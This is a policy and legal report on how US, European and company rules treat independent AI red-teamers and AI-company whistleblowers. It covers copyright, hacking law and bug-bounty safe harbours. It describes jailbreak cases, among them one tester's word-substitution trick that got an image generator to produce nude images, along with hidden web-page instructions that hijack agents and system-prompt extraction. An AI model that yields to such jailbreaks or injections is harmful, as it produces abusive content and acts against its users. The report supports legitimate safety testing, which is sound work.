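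The Justice Department section that prosecutes computer crime supported the request in an April 2024 letter. It said the existing exemption covered much research on the security and integrity of AI models but might not cover research outside "security" concerns. It thought the law should also exempt good-faith research into harmful outputs. Senator Mark Warner agreed, and wanted any exemption to include clear signs of good faith.

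Some of the opposition had little to do with AI research. Two bodies that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs worried that the wording could cover disc players and televisions containing AI. Other opponents said Congress should decide the matter, or that the real obstacle was the companies' terms of service, which the Copyright Office cannot change.

### Why the Copyright Office refused

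In October 2024 the Register recommended refusing the petition, and the Librarian did so. The Register accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. But she found that section 1201 was not what stood in its way. Companies that run a model on their own servers can close a researcher's account whatever copyright law allows. She also concluded that the researchers' usual methods were not circumvention, after considering three kinds of barrier:

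- Accounts. A researcher whose account the company has closed may open another with a different credit card. Her new login is valid, and most of the trial courts to consider the point have held that using a valid login is not circumvention, even without permission.
- Rate limits. Companies restrict how many prompts a user can send in a given time. Researchers often deal with this by making their software wait and try again, which is closer to obeying the limit than evading it. OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do it.
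- Safeguards. These include filters, hidden instructions and safety training. An access control in the legal sense requires something like a password, whereas a nearly infinite variety of prompts gets through these safeguards without one. The Register saw no evidence that a system processes a jailbreak prompt differently from any other.

She also thought it unlikely that researchers would violate section 1201 by training a model further in a way that weakens its safeguards.

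The Register was not persuaded by the evidence that section 1201 deterred researchers. More than 350 AI researchers and professionals had signed an open letter about legal risk, but the record contained no specific example of work abandoned because of section 1201. One team had limited its tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated jailbreak attempts led to account suspensions, but it did not say that it would have evaded the suspensions if not for section 1201. Midjourney banned a researcher who was studying whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures, but he opened two more accounts and finished the project.

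Abandoned work doesn't produce a paper, so examples are hard to find, but Boucher gives one in *On the Need for DMCA Exemptions for AI Red Teaming*. Boucher, who works in online trust and safety, discovered that an image generator would produce apparently unlimited nude images if he replaced forbidden words with related ones such as "beach party". The company had no private channel for reporting this, so he published his finding. The company suspended his account after a journalist reproduced the result. He later wanted to check whether the problem had been fixed, but decided not to open a second account because he believed that evading a suspension could violate section 1201.

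Boucher wrote this statement for the Hacking Policy Council to submit to the Copyright Office. The Register's recommendation does not discuss the statement, but her conclusion about new accounts directly addresses the fear that stopped him. He might have continued had he known of that conclusion.

### What the refusal gained

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law welcomed the Register's reasoning for cases where a company threatens a researcher with section 1201 over a jailbreak prompt. The company now has to explain why the Copyright Office was wrong. In one way this is better than an exemption, which would have expired after three years. The Register also worried that exempting good-faith researchers would imply that everyone else who used the same methods was breaking the law.

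But the Register's interpretation does not bind a court, and NTIA, another part of the government, disagreed with it. NTIA thought a prompt could be circumvention if it made a model reveal its system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions) after the developer had trained the model to withhold it. The Register stood by her view but based it on little evidence, and a judge with better evidence might prefer NTIA's.

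The copyright exemption for security research may not protect researchers who break encryption to study a model's harmful output. Suppose a phone app includes an encrypted image model. A researcher who decrypts the model on her own phone to look for a security flaw can rely on the exemption. If she decrypts it to find out whether it will undress people in photographs, the exemption may not apply. NTIA asked the Register of Copyrights to read "security or safety" broadly enough to cover some research on harmful output, but the Register declined.

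The Hacking Policy Council's draft would not have solved the problem for hosted models either, because it kept the requirement that the researcher own the device or have the operator's permission. Someone testing ChatGPT over the internet does not own OpenAI's servers, and if OpenAI gave permission, she would not need an exemption. NTIA would have dropped this condition. The Register had "significant reservations" about doing so, partly because large numbers of prompts cost the company money to process. This is a fair objection to an unlimited right to test, but a future exemption could meet it by requiring researchers to pay the normal price for their usage.

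The U.S. Copyright Office has already begun its next review of the rule. According to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), petitions for new exemptions were due on August 24, 2026, and the Office has sorted them into ten classes. The overview names only the repair class, so it does not show whether anyone has again requested an exemption for AI research. Supporters of the new proposals have until December 7 to submit evidence, and any new exemption would take effect in October 2027. Existing exemptions go through a simpler process, and the Register intends to renew the one for security research.

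### What counts as hacking

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main federal anti-hacking law. Among other things, it forbids people to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding their authorized access. It covers almost any computer connected to the internet. The basic offence carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if, for example, the offender acted for financial gain. For decades it was unclear whether someone could commit this crime merely by violating a website's terms of service.

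*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) concerned research much like an AI bias test. Computer scientists wanted to create profiles of fictitious job-seekers to test whether hiring websites discriminated. The sites' terms prohibited false information, so the researchers asked a federal court in Washington to protect them from prosecution. The judge held that breaking a public website's terms would not violate the Act, and dismissed the case because the researchers did not need protection. The ruling favours researchers, but it came from a trial court and does not bind other judges.

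The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. His job allowed him to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court ruled that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because a person does so only by entering parts of a computer that are off-limits to them, whatever their motive. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down. In a footnote, it left open whether a contract can make part of a computer off-limits or only a technical barrier can.

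An AI tester who logs in to her own account and types hostile prompts probably has authorised access under hacking law, even if the terms of service forbid those prompts. She would be at greater legal risk if a prompt made the system reveal other customers' conversations, since those are off-limits to her.

A ban can also affect whether access is authorised. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company acted without authorisation when it kept accessing Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. A tester who opens a new account after a ban might comply with section 1201 but still violate the anti-hacking law. So Boucher was probably wrong about copyright law, but he had some reason to be careful.

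### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

On May 19, 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act where the evidence shows good-faith security research. It took most of its definition of such research from the copyright exemption but left out the element about copyright infringement, which is irrelevant to hacking. The researcher must act solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results primarily to promote security or safety.

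Two other changes matter more to AI testers. The policy expressly covers online services as well as devices, and it does not require the researcher to own the machine or have permission. It can therefore protect someone who tests a hosted chatbot against the company's wishes, which the copyright exemption cannot do.

Foley & Lardner's *New DOJ CFAA Enforcement Policy Offers Solace* points out that the policy excludes people who look for security holes to extort money from the owners. Calling that work research does not bring it under the policy's protection. The exclusion is easy to apply when someone has sent a ransom demand, but harder when a researcher finds a flaw and asks whether the company pays rewards.

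The policy also says that prosecutors should not bring a case merely because someone broke the terms of a website that is open to the public, whether or not that person was doing security research. The department gave the example of creating fictional accounts on hiring or housing websites, which is close to what the researchers in *Sandvig* wanted to do. But the department regards further access as unauthorised once the operator has clearly withdrawn permission, for instance in a cease-and-desist letter.

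Together, these two promises leave a gap for AI testers. A tester with a valid account hardly needs the protection for security research, because the department does not want to prosecute breaches of terms anyway. If she returns after the company bans her in writing, the policy still protects her when she is looking for a security flaw, but it may not when she is checking whether the model discriminates against women or produces fake nudes.

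### What the policy leaves open

The policy is only an internal instruction to federal prosecutors. Defendants cannot use it as a defence in court, and it does not block private lawsuits (Krebs on Security, *What Counts as “Good Faith Security Research?”*, 2022). The Act lets people sue over violations, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year.

X, the social network, made such a claim in 2023 against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the nonprofit that later estimated how many sexualised images Grok had made. X objected to CCDH's research on hate speech and also sued for breach of contract. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024. He found, among other things, that X had not alleged a loss that the Act covers, such as damage to its computers. X appealed, and the dismissal alone had taken eight months of litigation, which a graduate student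 could not easily afford.

State prosecutors can also bring charges under state computer crime laws. In October 2021 a reporter at the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* found teachers' Social Security numbers in the source code of a Missouri government website, which anyone could view in a browser. He told the state, and the newspaper didn't publish the story until the state had fixed the site. Governor Mike Parson called for his prosecution anyway. Four months later, the county prosecutor declined to charge him, but the federal policy would not have prevented charges.

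A new administration could withdraw the policy without Congress's approval. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so someone who runs a test in December 2026 depends on the policy staying in place until the end of 2031, or at least on later prosecutors not charging people who relied on it.

### HackerOne's request and the department's answer

HackerOne's *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024) reached the Justice Department the day after the department had written in support of an AI exemption from section 1201. HackerOne asked the department to take the same approach to hacking law, with a charging policy that clearly protected good-faith AI red-teaming for non-security harms such as discrimination, toxic content and misinformation. It also proposed common rules for how independent testers should behave and disclose their findings.

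The department's answer was supportive but incomplete. Nicole Argentieri, then head of its Criminal Division, said that AI red-teaming would be "essential to ensuring the integrity and safety of AI systems". She announced a revision of the department's Vulnerability Disclosure Framework to cover AI, according to a press release from HackerOne (2024). The framework advises organisations on how to run programmes for outsiders who report flaws. It can help a researcher whose target has such a programme, but Boucher's target did not have one.

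A year later the charging policy still did not explicitly cover AI red-teaming. In *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), HackerOne told the White House science office that nobody had extended protection to this broader research, and asked the office to lead a government-wide effort. In 2026 HackerOne offered companies model terms for promising not to take legal action against good-faith AI researchers. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* presents this as a response to the department's lack of further guidance.

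HackerOne sells AI red-teaming, so it benefits if more people feel free to do it. Its letters do not cite any case of federal prosecutors charging a good-faith AI tester with hacking. The practical risk of prosecution is probably low. The Justice Department has twice said that it values this work, so it would probably give up little by clarifying its policy. The clarification would not help with abuse images, which would require a separate promise from prosecutors.

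### Belgium and Portugal

Belgium and Portugal protect security researchers through legislation. Belgium's law took effect in February 2023, and the country revised it in 2024 when it adopted new European cybersecurity rules. Portugal added an exception to its cybercrime law by decree in December 2025. In both countries, a researcher who meets the conditions does not commit the hacking offences listed in the law, so she does not have to rely on a prosecutor choosing not to charge her.

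| Condition | Belgium | Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | No intention to defraud or cause harm | Solely to find flaws and improve security by disclosing them, with no financial gain beyond normal professional pay |
| Limits on the test | Only what is necessary and proportionate to confirm the flaw | Only what is necessary, with no phishing, password theft, malware or attacks that overload a service |
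| Reporting | A short report within 24 hours of discovery and a full one within 72 hours, to the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre | Immediately, to the system's owner or operator and the national cybersecurity centre |
| Afterwards | No publication without the centre's consent | Keep any data confidential and delete it within ten days of the repair |

These conditions are stricter than the American definition of good faith, which has no deadlines. They are also easier to check, because a prosecutor can see when a report arrived but must partly guess what a researcher "primarily" wanted to achieve.

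The deadlines suit conventional security flaws, which a researcher can often confirm with one successful attempt. AI tests are frequently statistical. If a model produces one forbidden image in 300 attempts, the tester may not know for days whether she has found a real weakness, and it is unclear when her 24 hours begin. Portugal's deletion rule would also make it harder for another team to check her results. Belgium's restriction on publishing could be worse for someone like Boucher, who had no private way of reaching the company, although he would at least have had a public authority to report to.

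European law may define a flaw slightly more broadly than American law does. The EU's cybersecurity directive defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and EU law defines such threats to include events that could harm users and "other persons". A tester could argue that a jailbreak which lets strangers make fake nudes fits that definition. A model that ranks women's job applications below men's fits less well, because it does harm without anyone exploiting it. Either way, the Belgian and Portuguese exceptions concern computer crime and do not legalise abuse images.

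### Stalled reform in Germany and Britain

Germany has no comparable exception. A freelance programmer investigating a fault for a client found a plain-text password in software from the company Modern Solution. The password opened a database with information on hundreds of thousands of online shoppers. The company learned of the flaw, closed it and reported him to the police, who searched his home. A court in Jülich fined him €3,000 in January 2024 for accessing protected data, and higher courts let the conviction stand.

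The justice ministry published a bill in November 2024 that might have helped him. It would have allowed researchers to access a system if they intended to find a security flaw and report it to someone who could fix it, and if the access was necessary for that purpose. The governing coalition collapsed the same week. Its successor promised in 2025 to give security researchers legal certainty while preventing abuse, but had not passed a law by the end of that year.

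Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to access a program or data knowing one has no authority to do so. The Act has no public-interest defence. Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, gave money to a tsunami appeal online, then feared the website was a fake and tried a simple trick to see whether he could reach other parts of the server. A London court convicted him in 2005. The judge fined him £400 and expressed regret at having to find him guilty.

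Security companies have campaigned for a defence for years, and a government-commissioned review recommended one in 2023. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a statutory defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, subject to safeguards. Even the authorised AI testers that Parliament had in mind in April 2026 would still need an AI company's permission before getting past its access controls, because their planned defence does not cover computer misuse.

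### Whether protection changed researchers' behaviour

Voting machines are the best example of a change in behaviour. Two years after the copyright exemption first covered them, hackers at the DEF CON conference publicly took apart more than 25 pieces of election equipment and found flaws. The event became annual. The organisers could hardly have invited thousands of strangers to break digital locks while doing so was clearly illegal, though public worry about election security after 2016 must also have helped.

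Other evidence mostly shows that researchers fear the law. In a survey that an NTIA working group published in 2016, 60% of security researchers said that the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a company to disclose a flaw. In Germany, the Christian Democratic Union filed a criminal complaint against a researcher who had told it about a hole in its campaign app. In response, the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, announced in 2021 that it would no longer report flaws to the party. The party later apologised and withdrew the complaint.

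None of this measures how much additional research the exemption or the 2022 policy caused. Companies began paying far more for reports of flaws over the same years, which would have attracted researchers anyway. A survey that asked the same researchers about abandoned projects before and after a change in the law would be more informative, and would give the Copyright Office the kind of evidence it found missing in 2024.

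There is little sign that offenders have exploited the copyright exemption for security research. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) lists this exemption, and only the petition to renew the exemption for repairing medical devices met meaningful opposition. The lack of opposition is weak evidence about hacking, because the companies that usually object are worried about piracy. But those companies have had several chances to complain that pirates were posing as security researchers.

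People have misused the language of security research. In 2016 two hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through its programme for rewarding researchers, which made the payment look like an ordinary reward and helped to hide the theft for a year. But the hackers later pleaded guilty to extortion conspiracy, and a jury convicted Uber's security chief of covering up the breach.

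A 2024 dispute between the security firm CertiK and the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken was less clear. CertiK found a flaw in the exchange and used it to withdraw about $3 million over several days. It said that it was testing whether Kraken's alarms worked. Kraken accused CertiK of extortion because it did not return the money at once, though it eventually did. A much smaller withdrawal would have proved the flaw, so CertiK would have struggled to show that its test was proportionate under the Belgian rule.

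In both cases, the evidence of bad faith was what people did after finding the flaw, such as demanding or keeping money. That makes the American definition workable for hacking. It would be less reliable for abuse images, because an offender has the images he wants as soon as the model produces them. He could then report the weakness promptly, ask for nothing and keep a hidden copy.

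## What AI companies promise outside testers

An AI company can protect outside testers without a change in the law, by promising in writing not to sue them. Several large developers make this promise to people who look for ordinary security flaws, but are more reluctant to extend it to people who test whether a model will produce dangerous output. Promises not to close a tester's account are rarer still.

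### How terms of service deter testing

Red-teaming usually requires prompts that the company's terms forbid. During the campaign for a copyright exemption, 404 Media's *It May Soon Be Legal to Jailbreak AI to Expose How It Works* quoted OpenAI's terms, which told users not to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". A tester who tries a jailbreak has arguably broken such a term even if the model refuses. According to Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, companies did not allow outsiders to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to US national security.

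The most immediate risk is losing the account. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't judge how careful those tests were. A suspension can also stop a researcher's other projects, which often depend on the same account. The artist who showed that Midjourney reproduced copyrighted pictures lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and the company's bans on credit cards and email addresses made it harder to open new accounts.

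Lawsuits are a more distant threat, but companies have raised the possibility. Midjourney's terms warned users that if they knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and it cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Meta's Llama 2 licence ended a user's access if they used the model's output in intellectual property litigation. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of its models amounted to hacking.

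The best numbers on deterrence come from social media research. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 news report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying X because they feared that Elon Musk might sue them. Their evidence on AI is informal and leaves out anyone too worried to start testing. They observed that outside testers focused on Meta's Llama models, which they could download and test without an account, and on OpenAI's, which were capable, widely used and easy to access from a researcher's own software. Many researchers were still wary of testing OpenAI's models, although the company often enforced its rules loosely. If testers avoid companies that might suspend them, a company with strict enforcement may look safer than it is because fewer people have tested its models.

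### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Where safe harbours existed, they mostly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Only Google and Inflection gave users any reasons for enforcement decisions. Longpre and colleagues found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

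The proposal asked companies for two voluntary commitments. The first was a legal safe harbour, under which a company would promise researchers who followed its disclosure rules that it would:

- bring no claim under section 1201, the copyright law against breaking digital locks;
- treat their research as authorised under federal and state hacking laws;
- waive any terms of service that forbade the research;
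- make it known that they had acted in good faith if somebody else took legal action against them.

Researchers would have to test only systems the company had listed, report flaws promptly, and avoid disrupting the service or using other people's data. They would also have to keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The promise would cover tests for anything the usage policy forbids, including hate speech and abusive images. The company would not be the only one to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

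The second commitment was a technical safe harbour, a promise to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise the accounts of good-faith researchers. Companies could keep this promise by letting universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance. Each institution would get its own access keys and answer for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan had already acted as a go-between for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data. A company that wanted to keep control could instead publish its criteria, give reasons for its decisions and let suspended researchers appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer.

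OpenAI responded to a draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. Cohere's policy allowed stress testing and adversarial attacks if researchers disclosed the results properly, but it contained no explicit legal promise.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by many of the same researchers, is mainly about what happens after someone finds a flaw. It recommends a standard form for reporting AI flaws, company disclosure programmes that accept reports of more than security problems and protect researchers legally, and shared infrastructure for passing a report to everyone affected.

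The last recommendation matters because the same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and many products may use one model. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) asks researchers to send a separate report to each affected company. A shared channel would save them that work. It would need a different procedure for abuse images, because each forwarded copy could count as a separate act of distribution.

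### HackerOne's terms, clause by clause

HackerOne turned the idea of a legal safe harbour into standard wording in January 2026. Under HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a company that adopts the framework promises to:

1. Exempt good-faith AI research from any conflicting terms of service or usage policy, "on a limited basis".
2. Not bring legal action against the researcher or report them, even if they bypassed the system's technical protections.
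3. Take steps to make known that the research was in good faith if someone else brings legal action. The researcher has to ask for this, and the company need only share information it has.

The researcher must be testing, evaluating, investigating or correcting "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". The addition of "unintended outcome" matters because it can cover a biased answer or a fake nude even when there is no security flaw. The other conditions largely follow the Justice Department's 2022 policy on hacking, but here the results must primarily promote the security or safety of the AI system or its users.

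The 2022 policy protects people who act "solely" to test or correct a flaw. HackerOne left that word out of its AI statement, so a journalist who tests a chatbot partly for a news story may find it easier to qualify. The statement's reference to users is less helpful, because the victim of a fake nude may never have used the model that made it. A tester would have to argue that stopping such images makes the system itself safer, which seems reasonable but could be disputed.

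The statement gives several examples of conduct that may fall outside the definition:

- withholding findings until the company pays;
- doing unnecessary damage or taking sensitive data;
- reverse engineering or copying the system to build a competing product.

The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls. If a shop runs a customer service chatbot on another developer's model, the shop can authorise tests of its chatbot but can't waive the developer's rights. The research must also be "reported to us while this program is active", so the promise might not cover a tester who finds no problem and publishes that result without reporting it.

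HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for its customers, goes further than the statement. It advises companies not to decide alone whether research was in good faith, and not to withdraw protection retroactively. If a company and a researcher disagree, they should look to common practice in the field. Once a company switches on the AI safe harbour, only its account manager at HackerOne can switch it off. But adopting the safe harbour does not add any systems to the company's programme, so a company could display it and still leave its main chatbot out of the programme.

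The statement does not promise to keep accounts open. A test that the company has exempted from its usage policy should not count as a violation, but an automated filter may still suspend the account, and the statement provides no appeal. It therefore offers a legal safe harbour but not the technical one that Longpre and colleagues wanted. The statement also does not set a date after which the researcher may publish.

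### Who has adopted the terms

HackerOne (2026) did not name any company that had adopted the framework at launch. CyberScoop reports that a participating company can display a banner on its HackerOne profile, where testers can check for it.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbour. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but the AI safe harbour entry was blank in the May 2026 record of its public bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The entry was also blank for an older disclosure programme that Anthropic (2026) closed that month, although that programme had HackerOne's safe harbour for conventional security research. OpenAI runs its safety bounty on a rival platform, Bugcrowd, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. It could therefore copy HackerOne's wording but could not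 just turn it on.

### What the five developers offer

The evidence on OpenAI and Anthropic is fairly recent. The evidence on Google and Meta comes largely from the 2024 review, which did not cover xAI. A dash means that evidence is missing.

| Company | Legal action | Account suspension | Harms other than security | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safe harbour extended to academic model safety research in 2024 | Appeals process in 2024 | Pays for some safety flaws; public programme excludes jailbreaks (2026) | Needed OpenAI's permission under the 2023 rules |
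| Anthropic | No legal action over good-faith security research, as judged by Anthropic alone (2026) | No promise in the bounty policy (2026) | Outside the public bounty; separate programme for some jailbreaks | Needs Anthropic's written confirmation (2026) |
| Google | No safe harbour found in 2024 | Gave reasons in 2024; no appeals process found | Its AI bounty excluded jailbreaks at its launch in October 2025 | – |
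| Meta | Security research only, as judged by Meta alone (2024) | No appeals process found in 2024 | Not covered by the safe harbour in 2024 | – |
| xAI | – | – | January 2025 usage policy allowed bypassing safeguards only with permission | – |

In March, OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty, which pays for problems that may not count as security flaws, such as a hidden instruction on a web page that hijacks a user's AI agent. The attack has to work at least half the time. That threshold is sensible for a reward but too high for deciding what deserves legal protection, since a failure that occurs once in 300 attempts can still be dangerous when millions of people use the model.

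The programme also pays people who find ways to evade account bans, but this offer does not extend to banned researchers who return to continue an unrelated test. It would probably not have helped Boucher, who stopped testing an image generator because he feared that opening a second account was illegal.

OpenAI's public programme excludes jailbreaks, though the company may make case-by-case exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. OpenAI also runs private programmes for particular dangers. For its *Bio Bug Bounty*, researchers apply with their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a non-disclosure agreement if accepted. CyberScoop describes a similar arrangement for OpenAI's network of outside red-teamers. The company selects them and commissions their work, some for only five to ten hours a year.

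Anthropic asks people to email it about jailbreaks and other safety problems, but it excludes these from its bounty. It promises no legal action against people who research vulnerabilities "in accordance with this Policy", so it is doubtful whether someone who reports a jailbreak has any legal protection. The bounty rules would also be hard for a model tester to follow, because researchers must not keep any data they collect. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a separate programme that rewarded researchers for finding universal jailbreaks in safety filters the company had not yet deployed publicly.

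Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities but asks them to tell nobody else until it gives written permission. It sets no deadline for giving that permission. OpenAI's 2023 rules also required permission, but SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the company aimed to give it within 90 days. A fixed period would be better for researchers because a company with an embarrassing flaw has a reason to delay.

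Both companies can change their policies. Anthropic at least promises that the old terms will still apply to vulnerabilities already disclosed to it, but that promise does not cover a researcher who is halfway through a test when the policy changes.

### What a company cannot waive

Suppose a developer adopts HackerOne's statement in full, and an American tester then checks whether its image model will produce sexual images of children. The promise affects each step of the test differently:

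1. The prompt. The developer gives up its claims for breach of contract and for bypassing its safeguards. Its permission also makes a hacking charge much harder to bring. It has no effect on the offence of producing an obscene image of a child.
2. The log. The developer has no power to make possessing the image legal.
3. The copy. The developer cannot make it legal to send the image to a colleague either.
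4. The report. If the tester attaches the image to a HackerOne report, HackerOne receives a copy too. A written description would be safer.

The developer's legal duty to report child sexual abuse images to NCMEC also conflicts with its promise not to report the researcher, because HackerOne's wording makes no exception for that duty. The developer could use the Tech Coalition's template to explain that the image came from a test, but NCMEC and the police would still receive the report.

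State authorities can also enforce their own laws against abuse images, because the developer cannot waive the state's rights. If the image shows a real person, that person may be able to sue the tester, as the two girls' families sued Dean Boland over his court exhibits. The developer could at most tell the court or prosecutor that the tester acted in good faith. That might persuade a prosecutor not to bring charges, but a good motive was no defence for Lawrence Matthews.

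A tester who breaks the criminal law may also lose the company's protection. Anthropic's bounty rules require researchers to obey all applicable federal, state and local laws, so its promise not to take legal action would not cover an illegal test, even if Anthropic did not want to sue.

A company's promise is much more useful when the output is legal to make and keep, because the company can then remove most of the tester's risk. An American who asks a chatbot for attack code, or tests whether it ranks women's job applications below men's, mainly risks breaching the terms of service and perhaps hacking law.

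### Whether abusers would exploit the promise

A developer might reasonably worry that anyone it catches misusing its model will claim to have been testing it. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell researchers from abusers without significant cost to the company. They propose reviewing cases afterwards and approving researchers in advance.

Reviewing a tester's conduct afterwards works well for the promise not to sue. Anyone who claims protection has to show that they followed the disclosure rules, and someone who used a chatbot to commit fraud will struggle to show that they reported the flaw promptly. The promise does not cover conduct that was already illegal, and the company can still close an abuser's account, which is quicker than suing. The company gives up little beyond the cost of an occasional lawsuit over whether someone acted in good faith.

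Keeping accounts open is riskier, because someone collecting instructions for a biological weapon may have them all by the time a review ends. A company could instead suspend the account at once, have a person review the case within a few days, and restore access only if the test was genuine. Honest researchers would lose some time. Longpre and colleagues' draft would allow this, since companies would promise reasonable efforts and reinstatement under it, rather than complete freedom from suspension.

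For the most dangerous subjects, approving testers in advance is safer, as OpenAI does through the application process for its biology bounty. But a company that chooses its own testers can exclude its critics. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants, and that people without connections might never get a reply. Approval by a university would reduce that problem, though the university would be responsible for any misuse and might reject unusual projects. Independent testers such as Boucher would still need an institution to sponsor them.

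Checks on applicants can also be superficial, as the MIT team found when it ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus under a pseudonym. Besides confirming where a researcher works, an AI company would need to examine the proposed test and check afterwards how the researcher handled the results.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also recommends protecting researchers from both legal action and suspension if they disclose flaws responsibly, do not misuse sensitive information and do not otherwise break the law. Companies could offer this by contract before any legislation passes, and could promise not to retaliate against researchers for critical findings. Retaliation can be hard to prove if a company declines to renew a researcher's access, which is a good reason to have someone outside the company review such decisions.

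## Employees who report dangerous outputs outside the company

An AI company's employees are usually the first to see a dangerous output, but they have signed contracts that forbid them to share it. The promises that companies make to outside testers don't release employees from those contracts. Employees have some legal protection if they report a danger to the government, but very little if they take it to an outside evaluator or a newspaper.

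### What the employee risks

Suppose an engineer finds that an unreleased model gives expert help with a biological weapon, and she thinks her managers are ignoring the problem. If she sends a log of the exchange outside the company, the company can fire her, because American employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason. It can also sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement and claim that the log was a trade secret. The log may reveal hidden instructions or training methods that a competitor would want, whereas an answer that any customer could get from a public chatbot is hardly secret.

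Prosecution is less likely than a civil claim. Stealing trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison under section 1832 of the federal criminal code, in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Unlike a civil claim, the offence requires an intention to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and a person who only wants to give a warning lacks that intention.

Former employees may also lose money. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned because he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down after press coverage and that the law had offered him little help.

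### The trade secret immunity

Congress added an immunity for whistleblowers to trade secret law in 2016. According to the law firm Troutman, the purpose was to stop employers from bullying them with threats of a lawsuit. Section 1833(b) bars civil and criminal liability under any federal or state trade secret law if a person discloses the secret:

1. in confidence;
2. to a federal, state or local official, directly or indirectly, or to a lawyer;
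3. solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

The immunity also covers court documents filed under seal. Someone who sues an employer for retaliation may give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case, with similar precautions. The immunity applies to any individual, including a contractor who red-teams models. Employers must mention it in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that doesn't cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from an employee it failed to tell.

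The engineer only needs to suspect a violation, so she does not lose the immunity just because she turns out to be wrong. But she may first have to argue in court that it applies. In 2016 a federal judge in Massachusetts let an insurer pursue a trade secret claim against an employee who had given company documents to his lawyer, because the judge could not yet tell what the employee had taken or whether he had another use for it. Winston & Strawn's *Immunity granted for first time under Defend Trade Secrets Act* describes a 2018 case in which a Pennsylvania court applied the immunity to a dismissed manager. Her case was much easier than that of an engineer who copies a log on her own initiative, because she had disclosed her former employer's secrets to her own lawyer under a court order.

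The engineer's main difficulty is that the company may not have broken any law, because no general federal law forbids a company to build a model that can explain how to make a pathogen. She needs to suspect a related violation, for example that the company lied to customers or regulators about its safeguards, because the immunity does not cover her if she merely thinks the model is too dangerous to release.

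She also has to choose the right recipient. A private evaluator is not an official and usually not a lawyer. She could argue that she was reporting to the government "indirectly" through the evaluator, but she would have to show that this was her only purpose, and her argument would be weaker if the evaluator wanted the log for its own research. A journalist is an even worse choice, because publication ends confidentiality.

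Even if an employee's disclosure meets every condition of section 1833(b), the section limits only her liability under trade secret law. It does not stop the company from firing her, and it does not mention claims for breach of contract.

### What California's SB 53 adds

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who report suspected violations of law to the government or to a manager. SB 53, a 2025 state law on the most powerful AI models, added protection for reporting some dangers even when no law has been broken.

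California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, found that OpenAI and xAI were the only companies publicly known to have trained one in January 2026. The number has probably grown since, because developers keep using more computing power.

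Only a "covered employee" may report a danger that breaks no law, meaning someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Depending on how broadly this is read, it could include anyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Contractors do not qualify, although companies often hire them for red-teaming.

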